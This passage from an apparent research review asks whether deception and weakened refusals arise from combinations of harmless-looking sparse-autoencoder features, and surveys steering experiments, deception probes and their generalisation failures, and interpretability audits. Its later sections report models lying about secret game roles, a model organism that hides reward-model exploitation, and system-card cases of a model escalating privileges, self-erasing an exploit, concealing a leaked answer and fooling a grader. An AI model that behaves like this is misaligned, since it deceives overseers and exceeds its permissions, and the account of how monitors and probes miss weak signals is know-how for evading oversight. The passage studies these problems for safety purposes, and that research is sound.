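*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) gives a clearer example of changes that are harmless separately but harmful together. The researchers began with questions such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", to which small chat models tend to give very similar answers. Qwen3-1.7B's answers dwell on consciousness and the nature of reality. The researchers chose three features, labelled "philosophy-of-mind", "AI self-disclaimer" and "wonder/cosmos", that were more active on such answers than on recipes or instructions for changing a tyre.

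To suppress a feature, the researchers subtracted 500 units of its direction from the model's state at every token. Suppressing any one of the three features left the recipes and instructions intact. When they suppressed all three, the model wrote recipes with the right layout but nonsensical content. One tomato soup recipe listed its difficulty level as "Beginner (Vc. 100+)". The explanation of a car engine kept repeating "high-pressure".

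The three directions are nearly at right angles to each other, so suppressing them together moves the model's state by about 955 units, almost twice as far as suppressing one. Any change of that size might have done the same damage, so the researchers compared suppressing all three with several other changes that distort the state by a similar amount. They searched the outputs for placeholder codes like the one in the soup recipe, and separately for very short outputs or simple repetition.

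| What the researchers changed | Outputs with placeholder codes | Very short or repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 (9.7%) | 4.2% |
| The philosophy feature alone, suppressed twice as strongly | 1 of 90 (1.1%) | 4.4% |
| 50 random directions, one at a time | 6 of 2,400 (0.25%) | 8.5% |
| Five other trios of features | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% |

The placeholder codes seem to depend on which directions the researchers changed. A check by hand strengthens the contrast, since all seven outputs from the trio contained real nonsense, while three of the six from random directions were ordinary text in brackets. But the codes are only one kind of damage, and by the simpler measure, the random directions and the other trios did more harm than the original three features. The result shows that this trio breaks the model in a distinctive way, but the numbers are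 small, and four of the seven cases came from 12 attempts at a single recipe.

The comparison with the philosophy feature alone matters most for the hypothesis. Three changes of 500 units that do nothing separately may cause damage together because the particular combination matters, or because the total change exceeds some threshold. Suppressing one feature twice as strongly tests the second explanation. The study of the secrecy pair in Qwen3-4B did not include this check. Suppressing the philosophy feature alone produced placeholder codes about a ninth as often as suppressing the trio, which suggests that the combination itself matters. However, the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly, at 4.8% to 18.7% for the trio and 0.2% to 6.0% for the single feature.

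The same test gave mixed results in two other models. In Gemma-2-2B, turning up three similar features together ruined 21 of 36 recipes and instructions (58%), including a recipe for "Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup". Turning up one of them by the same amount ruined none, and random changes of the same total size ruined under 2%. But turning up that single feature twice as far ruined 39%, so part of the joint effect may come from the size of the combined change.

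In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing three features together damaged 5 of 24 outputs, while suppressing one feature by the same amount damaged none of 30. When the researchers matched the total size of the change, suppressing the single feature damaged 3 of 24, which is hardly different from 5 of 24 with so few outputs. At least for suppression, most of the apparent joint effect in Llama could be due to the larger total change.

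Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen interpret the Qwen result as substitution. When one of the three features is removed, the model can use the other two, and it fails only when all three are missing. In a conjunction, removing any one feature should be enough to stop the behavior. Tests that remove features one at a time can therefore miss substitution. If three features could each sustain a false answer without the others, removing any one of them would change nothing, and an auditor might wrongly conclude that none was involved. Turning up each feature separately would detect this better, since any one of them should be enough to produce the false answer.

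The experiment provides no support for the strict claim. The joint change was about 60% as long as the model's average state and rotated that state by roughly 50 degrees. In the plateau experiments, GPT-2's output began to change at about 40 degrees. The researchers also subtracted the full 500 units whether or not the features were active. On a soup recipe, where a philosophy feature would normally have little activity to remove, this pushes the state far past the point where the feature is off. The result was gibberish, which no user would mistake for a sincere answer, whereas deception requires a combination that changes what the model says while it remains fluent.

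### Labels that hold in only one range

The same researchers also found that a feature's apparent meaning can change with the strength of steering. They asked Qwen3-1.7B questions about its identity while varying the "AI self-disclaimer" feature. Without steering, 87.5% of answers contained a disclaimer such as "as an AI". Turning the feature up to +500 reduced this to 34.4%, although a feature that matched its label should have kept the figure high. Many answers at that strength took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher. At +1,000, no answers contained a disclaimer.

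Only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 without steering. The results were cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where turning a similar feature down by 200 units left about nine in ten answers intact. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97% to 61%, and the share using a collective "we" rose from 6% to 100%.

These cases resemble mislabelling, because the label fits one range of strength and fails in another. But the failures occurred under strong artificial steering, above the usual range in Qwen and below zero in Gemma, and an SAE feature's activation is never negative without steering. The LessWrong comment was about activations between zero and the range that the label describes. The experiment makes it more believable that a feature's meaning can vary with strength, but it didn't test those activations.

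It is also unclear how common such features are. The researchers screened the 50 Qwen features most closely linked to the introspective answers, at four steering strengths each, and found one candidate, whose output turned out to be a string of words separated by commas. The screen also failed to pick out the disclaimer feature, because it tested for a drop in the words typical of the texts that activate a feature most strongly, and for the disclaimer feature those words became more common. The researchers concluded that Qwen's text breaks down at the strengths needed to change its style, and they gave no estimate of how often labels fail.

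Their work on text quality shows that common checks can miss broken output, which matters for other experiments that combine features. Some outputs passed a widely used type of check for repeated words and very short answers, although their vocabulary was only about a third as varied as normal. Another common measure, how predictable the text is to the unsteered model, can give broken output a better score than normal text, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. Someone testing whether a group of features causes faulty code could easily mistake a general breakdown for a code error.

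### Looking for interactions in the activations

Two studies searched for interactions differently, by training SAEs that can represent them directly. Their reconstructions include one vector per active feature and can also include a vector that appears only when two features are active together. The size of that vector depends on the product of the two features' activations.

Claflin first trained an ordinary SAE with 50,000 features on the middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B. He then trained a second network to predict the SAE's reconstruction error from the active features. This network had a linear part, which adds up the features with new weights, and a nonlinear part based on products. For two features with activations f₁ and f₂ and learned weights v₁ and v₂, the nonlinear part reduces to

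½[(v₁f₁ + v₂f₂)² − (v₁f₁)² − (v₂f₂)²] = v₁v₂f₁f₂

The network removed about 23% of the SAE's error. Its linear part supplied 95.5% of that correction, and the products supplied the other 4.5%. Most of the error it removed was therefore another sum of features, which a larger or better SAE might have captured.

Claflin also trained the parts together, which worked better. He ran the model on the reconstruction and measured how much each part reduced the distortion in its output. The linear part alone reduced it by 50.9%, the nonlinear part alone by 8.6%, and both together by 51.9%, so the products added only one percentage point to what the linear part achieved alone.

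To look for effects on behaviour, he broke the second network's activity into 7,500 "integration features" and compared their responses to texts that were either formal or casual and either emotional or neutral. He selected the feature whose activity varied most across these four types of text and fixed it at different values. The effect on the model's preference for certain words depended on the combination of formality and emotion (p = 0.027). This is weak evidence that such interactions are widespread, because it is the only detailed positive case and the feature was chosen from thousands for its sensitivity.

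He also tried to label integration features from the texts that activated them most strongly, but mostly got words such as "that" or punctuation marks. Yet some of these features had measurable effects on the output. This is troubling for auditors because even if a harmful combination had its own feature in such a dictionary, the usual labelling method might not reveal what it was.

*PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) builds products of two and three features into the SAE. In one of its examples, a feature for "star" and a feature for "coffee" interact strongly in text about Starbucks, which neither label mentions. In another, "secret" and "WikiLeaks" combine in the invented word "WikiSecrets". These are harmless cases of a pattern that worries auditors, in which two accurate labels fail to give the meaning of the pair.

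In GPT-2 Small, the strength of these learned interactions was barely correlated (0.06) with how often the two features were active together. The ordinary statistical association between features' activations had a correlation of 0.82 with how often they were active together. Searching for pairs that co-occur unusually often, as Clarke and colleagues did, may therefore be a poor way to find pairs that interact.

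PolySAE could offer a better way to choose which combinations to check. The 10,000 most active features form about 50 million pairs, but only 292,361 of those had a non-negligible interaction. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to judge 70,000 of these, and it gave 8,550 (12%) a score above 0.9 out of 1 for matching the concept that the two features would suggest together. But the joint meaning of a dangerous pair wouldn't follow from its labels, so the pair would score badly and end up among the other 88%, along with pairs that mean nothing.

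The interaction terms did not make the reconstructions more accurate overall. For GPT-2 Small with a top-k SAE, the error was 0.55 with them and 0.52 without. They seem to be another way to describe information that an ordinary SAE can already represent, for instance with a dedicated Starbucks feature. Similarly, a red triangle can be described with two features, "red" and "triangle", or with a single "red triangle" feature, and the activations alone are not enough to choose between these descriptions.

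Koromilas and colleagues then tested whether pairs of features could steer GPT-2 when their decoder directions were added without the learned interaction. With directions for "Canada" and "oil", the model completed a sentence about a controversial pipeline with "Keystone XL". Across 324 combinations of prompts and concepts, adding the two directions made the intended word more likely in 71% of cases and less likely in three cases. This fits the summation reading, since adding two ordinary directions was enough to move the model towards a third concept. However, the main comparisons were with ordinary SAE directions and with no steering. "Canada" and "oil" weren't tested separately, so the result doesn't show that both were necessary.

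Neither tool is well suited to finding the interactions that the strict claim requires. Both multiply activations, so they can represent only tiny interactions between weak features, as the scaling argument predicts. A conjunction that responds fully to weak activations, like the capped neuron in the section on theory, would not fit that form.

### Steering that weakens refusals

Some of the best evidence that apparently harmless changes can add to a harmful direction comes from steering vectors, which are directions that researchers calculate by comparing a model's activations on contrasting prompts, without using an SAE. Adding one can change a model's tone or apparent personality, but can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, even when the vector has nothing to do with refusal.

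Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measured this side effect in three open models. Their vectors represented self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). Power-seeking sounds worrying, but the other two would probably not alarm an auditor. Li and Kasneci tested the models on harmful requests, many disguised to get past refusals, and averaged the results over the three vectors.

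| Model | Harmful answers without steering | With the original vectors | With the corrected vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

The correction is rank-one, meaning it removes the part of a steering vector that lies along a single direction. If that direction were the second coordinate axis, for example, the vector (5, 1) would become (5, 0). The researchers used optimisation to find a direction whose removal would restore refusals without weakening the vector's intended effect or making the model refuse harmless requests. After correction, the intended effect averaged between 88% (Qwen2.5-14B) and 113% (Llama) of its original size. In a test on one vector, removing two, four or eight directions balanced these aims no better than removing one.

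This is roughly what we would expect under the summation reading. A vector can point mainly towards something innocent and still have a small component along a direction that weakens refusals, just as each of the sixteen features in the theoretical example had a small component along w. If several vectors shared such a component, adding them together might weaken refusals even if each alone had too little effect to matter. Li and Kasneci didn't test combinations, so this combined effect is an inference. Their vectors also don't meet the definition of a benign feature, because applying just one could increase harmful answers.

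The harm may not come entirely from a single component that can be subtracted. In both Qwen models, the corrected vectors made harmful answers rarer than they were without any steering, so what remained of the vectors seems to have strengthened refusals. If the effect were purely additive, subtracting a vector instead of adding it should also reverse the effect. This was largely true in the Qwen models, but in Llama both adding and subtracting the vectors tended to weaken refusals. The vectors may be interacting with the rest of the model's state. The result may also come from averaging over three vectors when the starting rate of harmful answers was only 1.5%, which left plenty of room for increases and almost none for decreases.

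The direction that mattered was different from the "refusal direction", which earlier research had found to control much of a model's tendency to refuse. Removing the steering vectors' component along the refusal direction helped only a little, lowering the rate of harmful answers in Qwen2.5-7B from 35.0% to 33.6%. An auditor who approved vectors because they overlapped little with the refusal direction would have missed most of the problem.

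## Detecting deception from many features at once

If deception comes from several harmless-looking features acting together, a detector that uses many features at once might catch it even when every feature labelled "deception" is inactive. A 2025 study reported nearly this pattern. But a detector can also succeed by relying on one strong signal or on the topic of a conversation, so its success alone is weak evidence about how the model represents deception.

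### Lying about a secret role

*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) used an adapted version of Secret Hitler, a party game in which players belong to secret teams. The researchers gave each language model an invented record of five rounds and assigned it the role of Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president. In the sixth round, the other players asked the model directly which team it was on. The rules banned lying, but nobody enforced the ban, and the researchers instructed the model to play ruthlessly to win.

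All 38 models lied at least once. The number of trials ranged from 2 to 30 per model, so the study gives only a rough idea of how often each one lies. Grok 3, for example, lied in two of ten trials. The political theme doesn't seem essential, because all six models tested on a version about snails and slugs also lied at least once.

The researchers then examined Gemma 2 with a public collection of SAEs. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive during most of the lies. Only one relevant feature, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active.

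DeLeeuw and colleagues also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by adjusting more than 100 features with labels related to deception. Even with such features at their lowest setting, the model continued to claim that it was a snail when it was the leader of the slugs. Adjusting banana-related features with the same tool did stop the model from mentioning bananas. They concluded that either the labels are inaccurate or strategic deception comes from "distributed computations" that individual features don't reveal.

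The second explanation resembles the LessWrong hypothesis, but the experiment gives no reason to prefer it to the first. The labelled features may respond to text about deception, and a model that falsely writes "I am a Liberal" is lying but not writing about deception. The dictionary might also lack a feature for lying about one's own role, or such a feature might exist only at a layer that the SAE doesn't cover. Or the lie might depend on a single strong feature for winning games, which would have an innocent label but wouldn't need to combine with other features.

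Several features might also substitute for one another, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen proposed for their trio of philosophical features. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report turning down many features together, so their result can't rule this out. Their result contrasts with the Qwen3-4B experiment, in which turning down two secrecy features ended the concealment on every prompt.

The active secrecy feature makes the failure less complete, since an auditor who noticed it would have had some warning. However, the game is about secret roles, so the feature might be just as active when a model answers honestly. Comparing lies with honest answers from the same game would show whether the feature responds to lying or to the game's secret roles.

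### Making a trade or refusing it

The same researchers had more success when they ignored the labels. They wrote 149 prompts that gave a model acting as a stock trader a chance to use inside information. They sorted a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's answers into those that made the trade, those that identified it but didn't make it, and refusals, which also included all other answers. They then compared the average activation of every feature between the answers that made the trade and the refusals. In two-dimensional plots of the activations, these groups formed separate clusters. The pattern appeared with SAEs for both the 70-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

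Four of the features that differed most were labeled "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation", "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns". Together, these harmless-looking features may show only whether an answer contains a trade, not whether it involves misconduct. A model that places an order has to write a quantity and an instruction to trade, and a model that refuses may well mention the law.

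A model can also make an illegal trade without deceiving anyone. A closer test of deception would use only answers that make the trade and compare those that admit to using inside information with those that hide it. The plots show a visible separation, but DeLeeuw and colleagues give no score for how well the pattern classifies new prompts.

Their ranking also favours strongly active features, because it uses the absolute difference between the two averages. A feature that rises from 20 to 22 ranks above one that rises from 0 to 1. If deception depended on many small increases, the features responsible could rank low.

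### Concealing or admitting an objective

Anthropic designed a model for practising audits. It was trained to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it does so. A public version, based on Llama 3.3 70B, comes with 3,573 pairs of responses. Each pair answers the same prompt, with one response concealing the objective and the other admitting it, so the two can be compared with the subject held fixed.

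Hoffend, an independent researcher, ran the responses through the trained model and compared the resulting activations using an SAE with 65,536 features. He reports in *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* that 43 features differed reliably between concealment and confession. To limit false positives, he divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of features, which gives about 0.00000076. One of the five features he listed as passing this threshold has a p-value above it, so the count of 43 may be slightly off.

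Hoffend described two of the features from texts that strongly activated them. One responds to stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". The other responds to praise for a question, often followed by a change of subject. Neither description mentions deception, and an auditor might easily ignore both features.

The differences were small, but they can be compared with those in the original Llama model, which has no hidden objective. Any difference in that model's activations between the two kinds of response must come from the text. Hoffend also tracked four features through three stages of training. The table gives each feature's average activation on concealing responses minus its average on confessing ones.

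| Feature | Original model | After learning about reward-model errors | After training to exploit them | After training to resist questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise and deflection | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
| Stock phrases about being an AI | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| Feature 33404, no description | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| Feature 57634, no description | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

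About half of the final difference in the praise feature was already present in the original model, so the wording of the responses can account for that half. For the stock-phrase feature, the difference in the original model was an eighth as large as the final one. Training seems to have created almost all of the difference in feature 33404. Feature 57634, a weaker candidate because it missed the strict significance threshold, had a larger difference in the original model than in the final one.

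Hoffend concluded that the two deflection features emerged only after training to resist questioning. This fits the stock-phrase feature well but the praise feature less well, because the praise feature's difference was present in the original model, disappeared during the first two stages and then came back twice as large.

Two other checks support a link with concealment. The difference disappeared on another dataset of about 57,000 examples, which contrasted responses that did and did not exploit reward-model errors. It also disappeared when Hoffend included the whole conversation instead of only the final response, so it seems to depend on the wording of that response.

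This result is one of the closest matches to the hypothesis so far, since several features with ordinary descriptions differ slightly when a response hides an objective. But Hoffend did not change any of the features, so they may be by-products of evasive phrasing rather than causes of it. The model was also processing responses from a dataset, not generating them. And because each feature differed on its own, the result does not show that a combination matters.

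The analysis can't show whether the activations were weak, either. Hoffend averaged the model's state over all the tokens in a response before passing it to the SAE. Suppose a feature receives an input of 10 on one token and zero on the other 99, and the SAE ignores inputs below 0.5. The average input is 0.1, so the feature appears inactive even though it was strongly active on one token. Hoffend acknowledged that averaging may hide the normal sparsity of SAE features. He also didn't report maximum activations, so readers can't judge whether a difference of 0.0398 is large for a particular feature.

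### Why a working probe does not settle the question

A linear probe computes a score w·x + c from an activation vector x, using a direction w and a constant c learned in training. A higher score means a higher estimated likelihood that the answer is deceptive.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained such a probe on simple factual statements, as Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. Each statement appears twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to recognise which instruction preceded it. The method leaves out the last few tokens of each statement so that the probe has to rely on the apparent intention rather than on whether the statement turns out to be true.

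The probe then detected deception in quite different settings, with an AUROC above 0.96 on tests of concealed insider trading and of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive answer higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

To see what this implies for individual features, replace x with the SAE's reconstruction plus its error, e:

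w·x + c = w·b + Σ aᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·e + c

If w has length one, each feature adds its activation times its cosine with w to the probe's score. The sixteen weak features from the section on theory therefore add 4, as would a single deception feature with an activation of 4. The reconstruction error could also add 4 without any feature contributing, so the probe's score can't distinguish these three cases.

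A linear probe only adds up weighted features, but it can detect even a pure conjunction. Let A and B each be 1 when a particular harmless feature is present and 0 otherwise. The score A + B − 1.5 is positive when both features are present and negative otherwise. A high AUROC is therefore consistent with an ordinary deception feature and with all three readings of the hypothesis.

An auditor with a good probe could still detect deception without knowing which features cause it, if the probe works on kinds of deception that were not in its training data.

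### How well deception probes generalise

Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten datasets of deceptive and honest answers from Gemma 2 9B. Its average AUROC was 0.689. The score was 0.984 for a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.374 for a dataset that pressures models to contradict facts they have learned. A score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive answers.

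In one example, a prompt told the model to protect Boeing's reputation, even by omitting information, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the standard probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie.

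They then trained probes for 16 kinds of deception, including evasion, exaggeration and concealment. Choosing the best probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, although they used the test results to choose. The 16 probes fell into four groups according to how similarly they scored the same answers, and one group contained only the counterfeiting probe. This suggests several deception directions rather than a single general one. But each probe still uses a single direction, and probes trained on examples from the same dataset as the test scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. So the activations usually contained a signal that a probe could detect, but the direction learned from one kind of deception often failed on another.

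Instructed deception seems to produce a partly different signal from deception that a model chooses without being told. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the two in Llama-3.1-70B. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for false statements and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 typically for random directions. The two directions therefore overlap, but much of each is specific to one kind of deception.

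Probes trained on spontaneous deception classified instructed deception with 98% accuracy, while probes trained on instructed deception classified spontaneous deception with at most 89% accuracy. Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, which may force a probe to learn a more general signal. Spontaneous deception matters more for testing the LessWrong hypothesis, but the datasets with the clearest labels usually contain instructed lies.

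Other studies also find a deception signal that is shared but not uniform. *Rift* (2026) describes a deception probe that transfers between small models from different families, with an average AUROC of 0.821. Because the models' activation vectors aren't directly comparable, the probe uses each activation's cosine similarity to 48 shared reference examples. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters and lied because they were told to.

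In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) tried to isolate the part of the deception signal that transfers to new settings. They trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations in role-playing scenarios and split the activations into principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. A probe using the full activations scored 0.706 on reports about insider trading. Using labelled test examples to choose about 15 of the first 100 components raised the score to 0.929. On sandbagging, using about 14 components raised it from 0.606 to 0.832.

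This result shows that discarding misleading parts of the activation helps a probe generalise. It doesn't show how many features the remaining parts contain, so it isn't evidence that deception consists of 15 weak signals. The components depend on how the training activations vary, and a single feature's direction can be spread over many of them. For example, the direction (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) in three dimensions uses every coordinate but is still a single direction.

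Yoo and Skapars also had a language model describe each component from its highest- and lowest-scoring examples, then choose the components likely to generalise. It chose 19 without using any test labels, and these raised the insider-trading score to 0.881 but the sandbagging score only to 0.662. Reading examples from both ends of a component's range can evidently help, even though a component need not correspond to a single concept.

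### Looking for interactions with probes

If deception depended on features occurring together, a probe that multiplies pairs of inputs might outperform one that only adds them. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) compared the two kinds of probe on four datasets. In Gemma-2-27B, the pairwise probe had an average AUROC of 0.56, against 0.50 for the linear probe. At a similar depth in Mistral Small 3.1, the pairwise probe did worse, with 0.39 against 0.46.

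We can conclude little about conjunctions from these scores, because they are either too close to chance or too far below it. The training data contained direct lies, omissions and exaggerations, while the tests included models that gave false answers in harmful contexts or kept a user's gender secret. The Mistral probes scored only 0.12 to 0.19 at the deeper layer when the model denied having hazardous knowledge. A probe trained on examples from the same dataset, using activations after a follow-up question about deception, scored 0.95, so the failure was not due to a lack of information. A pairwise probe can fail because it learns the wrong combinations from its training examples, even if some other combination matters.

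Replacing Gemma's activations with 131,072 SAE features didn't help either. The linear probe's average fell slightly, from 0.50 to 0.48. If deception were hard to detect only because features overlap, the SAE should have improved detection, but this test's results were also too close to chance to rule out that explanation.

Moustafa and colleagues repeatedly removed the directions that linear probes had learned. In Mistral, this reduced the score on one dataset only from 0.84 to 0.82. They took this as a sign that the deception signal is partly distributed over several directions. This result is consistent with many weak features, but also with a few strong signals that each reveal the same lie, such as an assigned role and an unusually persuasive tone.

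Luikham's steering experiments show that the features that help a probe classify a finished answer may not be the ones that cause the deception. A probe trained on the last token before a spontaneous response was only 53% accurate, barely better than guessing. Yet directions calculated at that token were the most effective for changing the model's answers. Subtracting the direction calculated from instructed deception turned 97% of spontaneous false answers into honest ones, compared with 35% for random directions. The number of scenarios was small, but the gap is large.

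### Describing a whole activation in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) also reads the whole activation, but produces a description instead of a score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds each NLA from two copies of the model under study. The first copy writes a short description of an activation vector, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the resulting NLAs captured 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

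The first copy can use any words, so its description isn't limited to the entries in a dictionary. If sixteen weak features add up to a deception direction, the description could mention deception without naming any of the sixteen. But the training objective measures squared distance, so omitting a component that makes up 1% of the total variance adds almost nothing to the loss. An NLA could therefore miss a small signal that strongly affects behaviour.

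The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, a description might correctly identify the subject but name a source the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more often true. They recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and checking them with other methods.

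That approach helped explain a misleading answer from Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 in advance. They referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers thought it had noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

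A separate analysis of SAE features supported this account, finding that a feature for numbers ending in 91 outweighed one for numbers ending in 92. Features with harmless labels contributed to a misleading report, much as the broad claim would predict. But the case involves two competing answers, and the analysis doesn't show that either activation was weak or that a group of features was needed.

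NLAs have also revealed a clearer attempt to mislead. When Anthropic told its model Claude Mythos Preview to complete a programming task without macros, the model used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. The NLA descriptions referred to a grader and presented the variable as a way to fool it, but the model's written output did not mention this.

In other tests, NLAs detected signs that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being evaluated but didn't say so. These signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts for 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% of ordinary coding sessions. A model that suspects a test could behave better than it otherwise would, although the suspicion itself isn't deceptive.

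Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared NLAs with SAEs in an audit of another model with a hidden habit of exploiting reward-model errors. AI auditors with an NLA could identify the underlying objective without access to the training data. An SAE didn't reliably help them, because it revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not one for the idea that connected them.

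The training data offers a simpler explanation for this result than separate harmless features hiding a worrying whole. The SAE was never trained on the invented documents that taught the model about reward-model errors, so its dictionary may have lacked the relevant concept. The NLA's own training didn't include those documents either, but it started as a copy of the model that had learned from them, so its success might come from that inherited knowledge as much as from reading the activation as a whole.

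### Features active during real cover-ups

System cards, the reports that AI companies publish about new models, sometimes describe what was active inside a model while it misbehaved. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview examines two cover-ups by earlier versions of the model during coding sessions inside the company.

In one session, the model lacked permission to edit certain files and found a way to run code with greater privileges. Features associated with backdoors, vulnerabilities and malware were active as it planned the exploit. The model also made the exploit disable itself afterwards, explaining in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions were active while it wrote and cleaned up the exploit.

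In the other session, the model had instructions not to read database records that contained the answer to its task, but it ran an overly broad search that displayed the answer anyway. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search, which suggests that it exposed the answer by accident. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for possessing privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the leaked value without disclosing how it had found it, and widened the confidence interval to avoid suspicion. Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active during this step.

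These cases are stronger evidence against the hypothesis than most laboratory tests, because a capable model deceived people during real work while features with accurate, worrying labels were active. An auditor reading those labels would have seen the problem. But there are only two cases. The model also partly described its intentions in writing, calling one plan "sneaky", and some of the features may have responded to those words. Anthropic observed the features without removing them, so other features could have contributed to the deception.

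Larger-scale monitoring may miss weak activations by design. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of the card, Anthropic automatically sampled transcripts from the model's training and flagged those in which features for concepts such as deception reached the 99th percentile of their activations. This filter would not flag a transcript in which many features were only weakly active, so finding none among the flagged transcripts would be no evidence that they don't occur.

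The card also shows that a feature's effect can depend on how strongly it is activated. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active when the model searched a computer for login credentials it wasn't supposed to use. Turning the feature down made the model pursue its task by ordinary means. Turning it up moderately also reduced the credential search, because the model more often recognised the action as unsafe and refused. But in some other settings, moderate increases made misaligned actions more common, and only larger increases led to refusals.

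Anthropic suggests that a small push towards this feature evokes the bad idea, while a large one also evokes the negative associations that lead the model to refuse. This weakens the objection to the strict claim that a feature which does harm at low strength should do at least as much at high strength. An auditor who tested such a feature only near its maximum would see refusals and might wrongly conclude that it was safe. However, the auditor could still recognise the risk from the feature's label, and a single feature was enough to change the behaviour.

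## Case studies of errors traced to harmless features

Most of the experiments so far started with a set of features and looked for harm. Some researchers have instead started with a wrong answer and traced which parts of the model produced it. In several of these cases, they traced the error to components with harmless descriptions, as the broad claim predicts. Whether these cases also fit the strict claim depends on how active the components were and whether the error needed more than one of them.

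### Is 9.11 larger than 9.8?

Some language models answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. In October 2024, Meng, Huang and colleagues at the research organisation Transluce examined this mistake in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a tool called Monitor that groups a model's most active neurons by their descriptions. Neurons for Bible verses and dates were active, and suppressing them made the model more accurate. The likely connection is that verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8, and 11 September comes after 8 September.

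The case supports the broad claim, since no auditor would worry about a neuron for Bible verses, but it fits the strict claim poorly. A tool that displays the most active neurons will tend to miss weakly active ones, and suppressing a whole group doesn't show whether one neuron would have been enough. These were also single neurons rather than SAE features, and another model had written their descriptions.

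*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a simpler explanation, attributing this kind of mistake to how models divide text into tokens. "9.11" often becomes "9", "." and "11", while "9.9" becomes "9", "." and "9". A model that compares the last tokens will rank 9.11 as larger. This explanation is compatible with the one involving Bible verses, because comparing the last tokens gives the right order for verses and dates.

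A model's answer to the same numerical comparison can change with the prompt format. Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, asked the same Llama model "Which is bigger: 9.8 or 9.11?" in three formats. The model was always wrong when the prompt used the labels "Q:" and "A:", and always right in a plainer format that ended with "Answer:". For the official chat format, Sandoval gives an error rate of 95% in one part of the paper and 100% in another. Sandoval ran each prompt 1,000 times, but with random sampling switched off, so the repeats add little to a single run.

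Sandoval's other number pairs don't fit either explanation well. If the model were ordering verses or comparing last tokens, it should also put 8.12 above 8.7 and 3.25 above 3.4. But it got both of these pairs right in the question-and-answer format, where it failed on 9.11. It also got the pair 10.9 and 10.11 wrong. A strong association with the attacks of 11 September might explain the error on 9.11, but not the one on 10.11.

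The right and wrong answers involved mostly the same features, but at different strengths. At layer 10, Sandoval compared 20 SAE features from each format and found that 16 were shared. A feature labelled as a detector of the question-and-answer format had an activation of 15.1 when the model was wrong and 9.8 when it was right. For a feature labelled as detecting question prefixes, the activations were 4.6 and 2.8. An auditor who only listed the active features would see little difference between the two runs. However, Sandoval didn't test whether changing these features would change the answer, and comparing two formats doesn't show whether an activation is weak compared with that feature's usual level.

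Changing the model's attention, which moves information between tokens, did change the answer. Copying layer 10's attention patterns from the working format into the failing one corrected the mistake, and copying them the other way caused it. Each layer has 32 attention heads, which work in parallel. Sandoval reports that any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads were enough to correct the mistake and that seven never were. Several components therefore seem to be needed, though a right-or-wrong score can't show whether they work only in combination or their separate effects simply add up. The paper is also inconsistent about how many heads are needed. One passage states that all 32 are necessary, and a figure caption implies that a single even-numbered head is enough.

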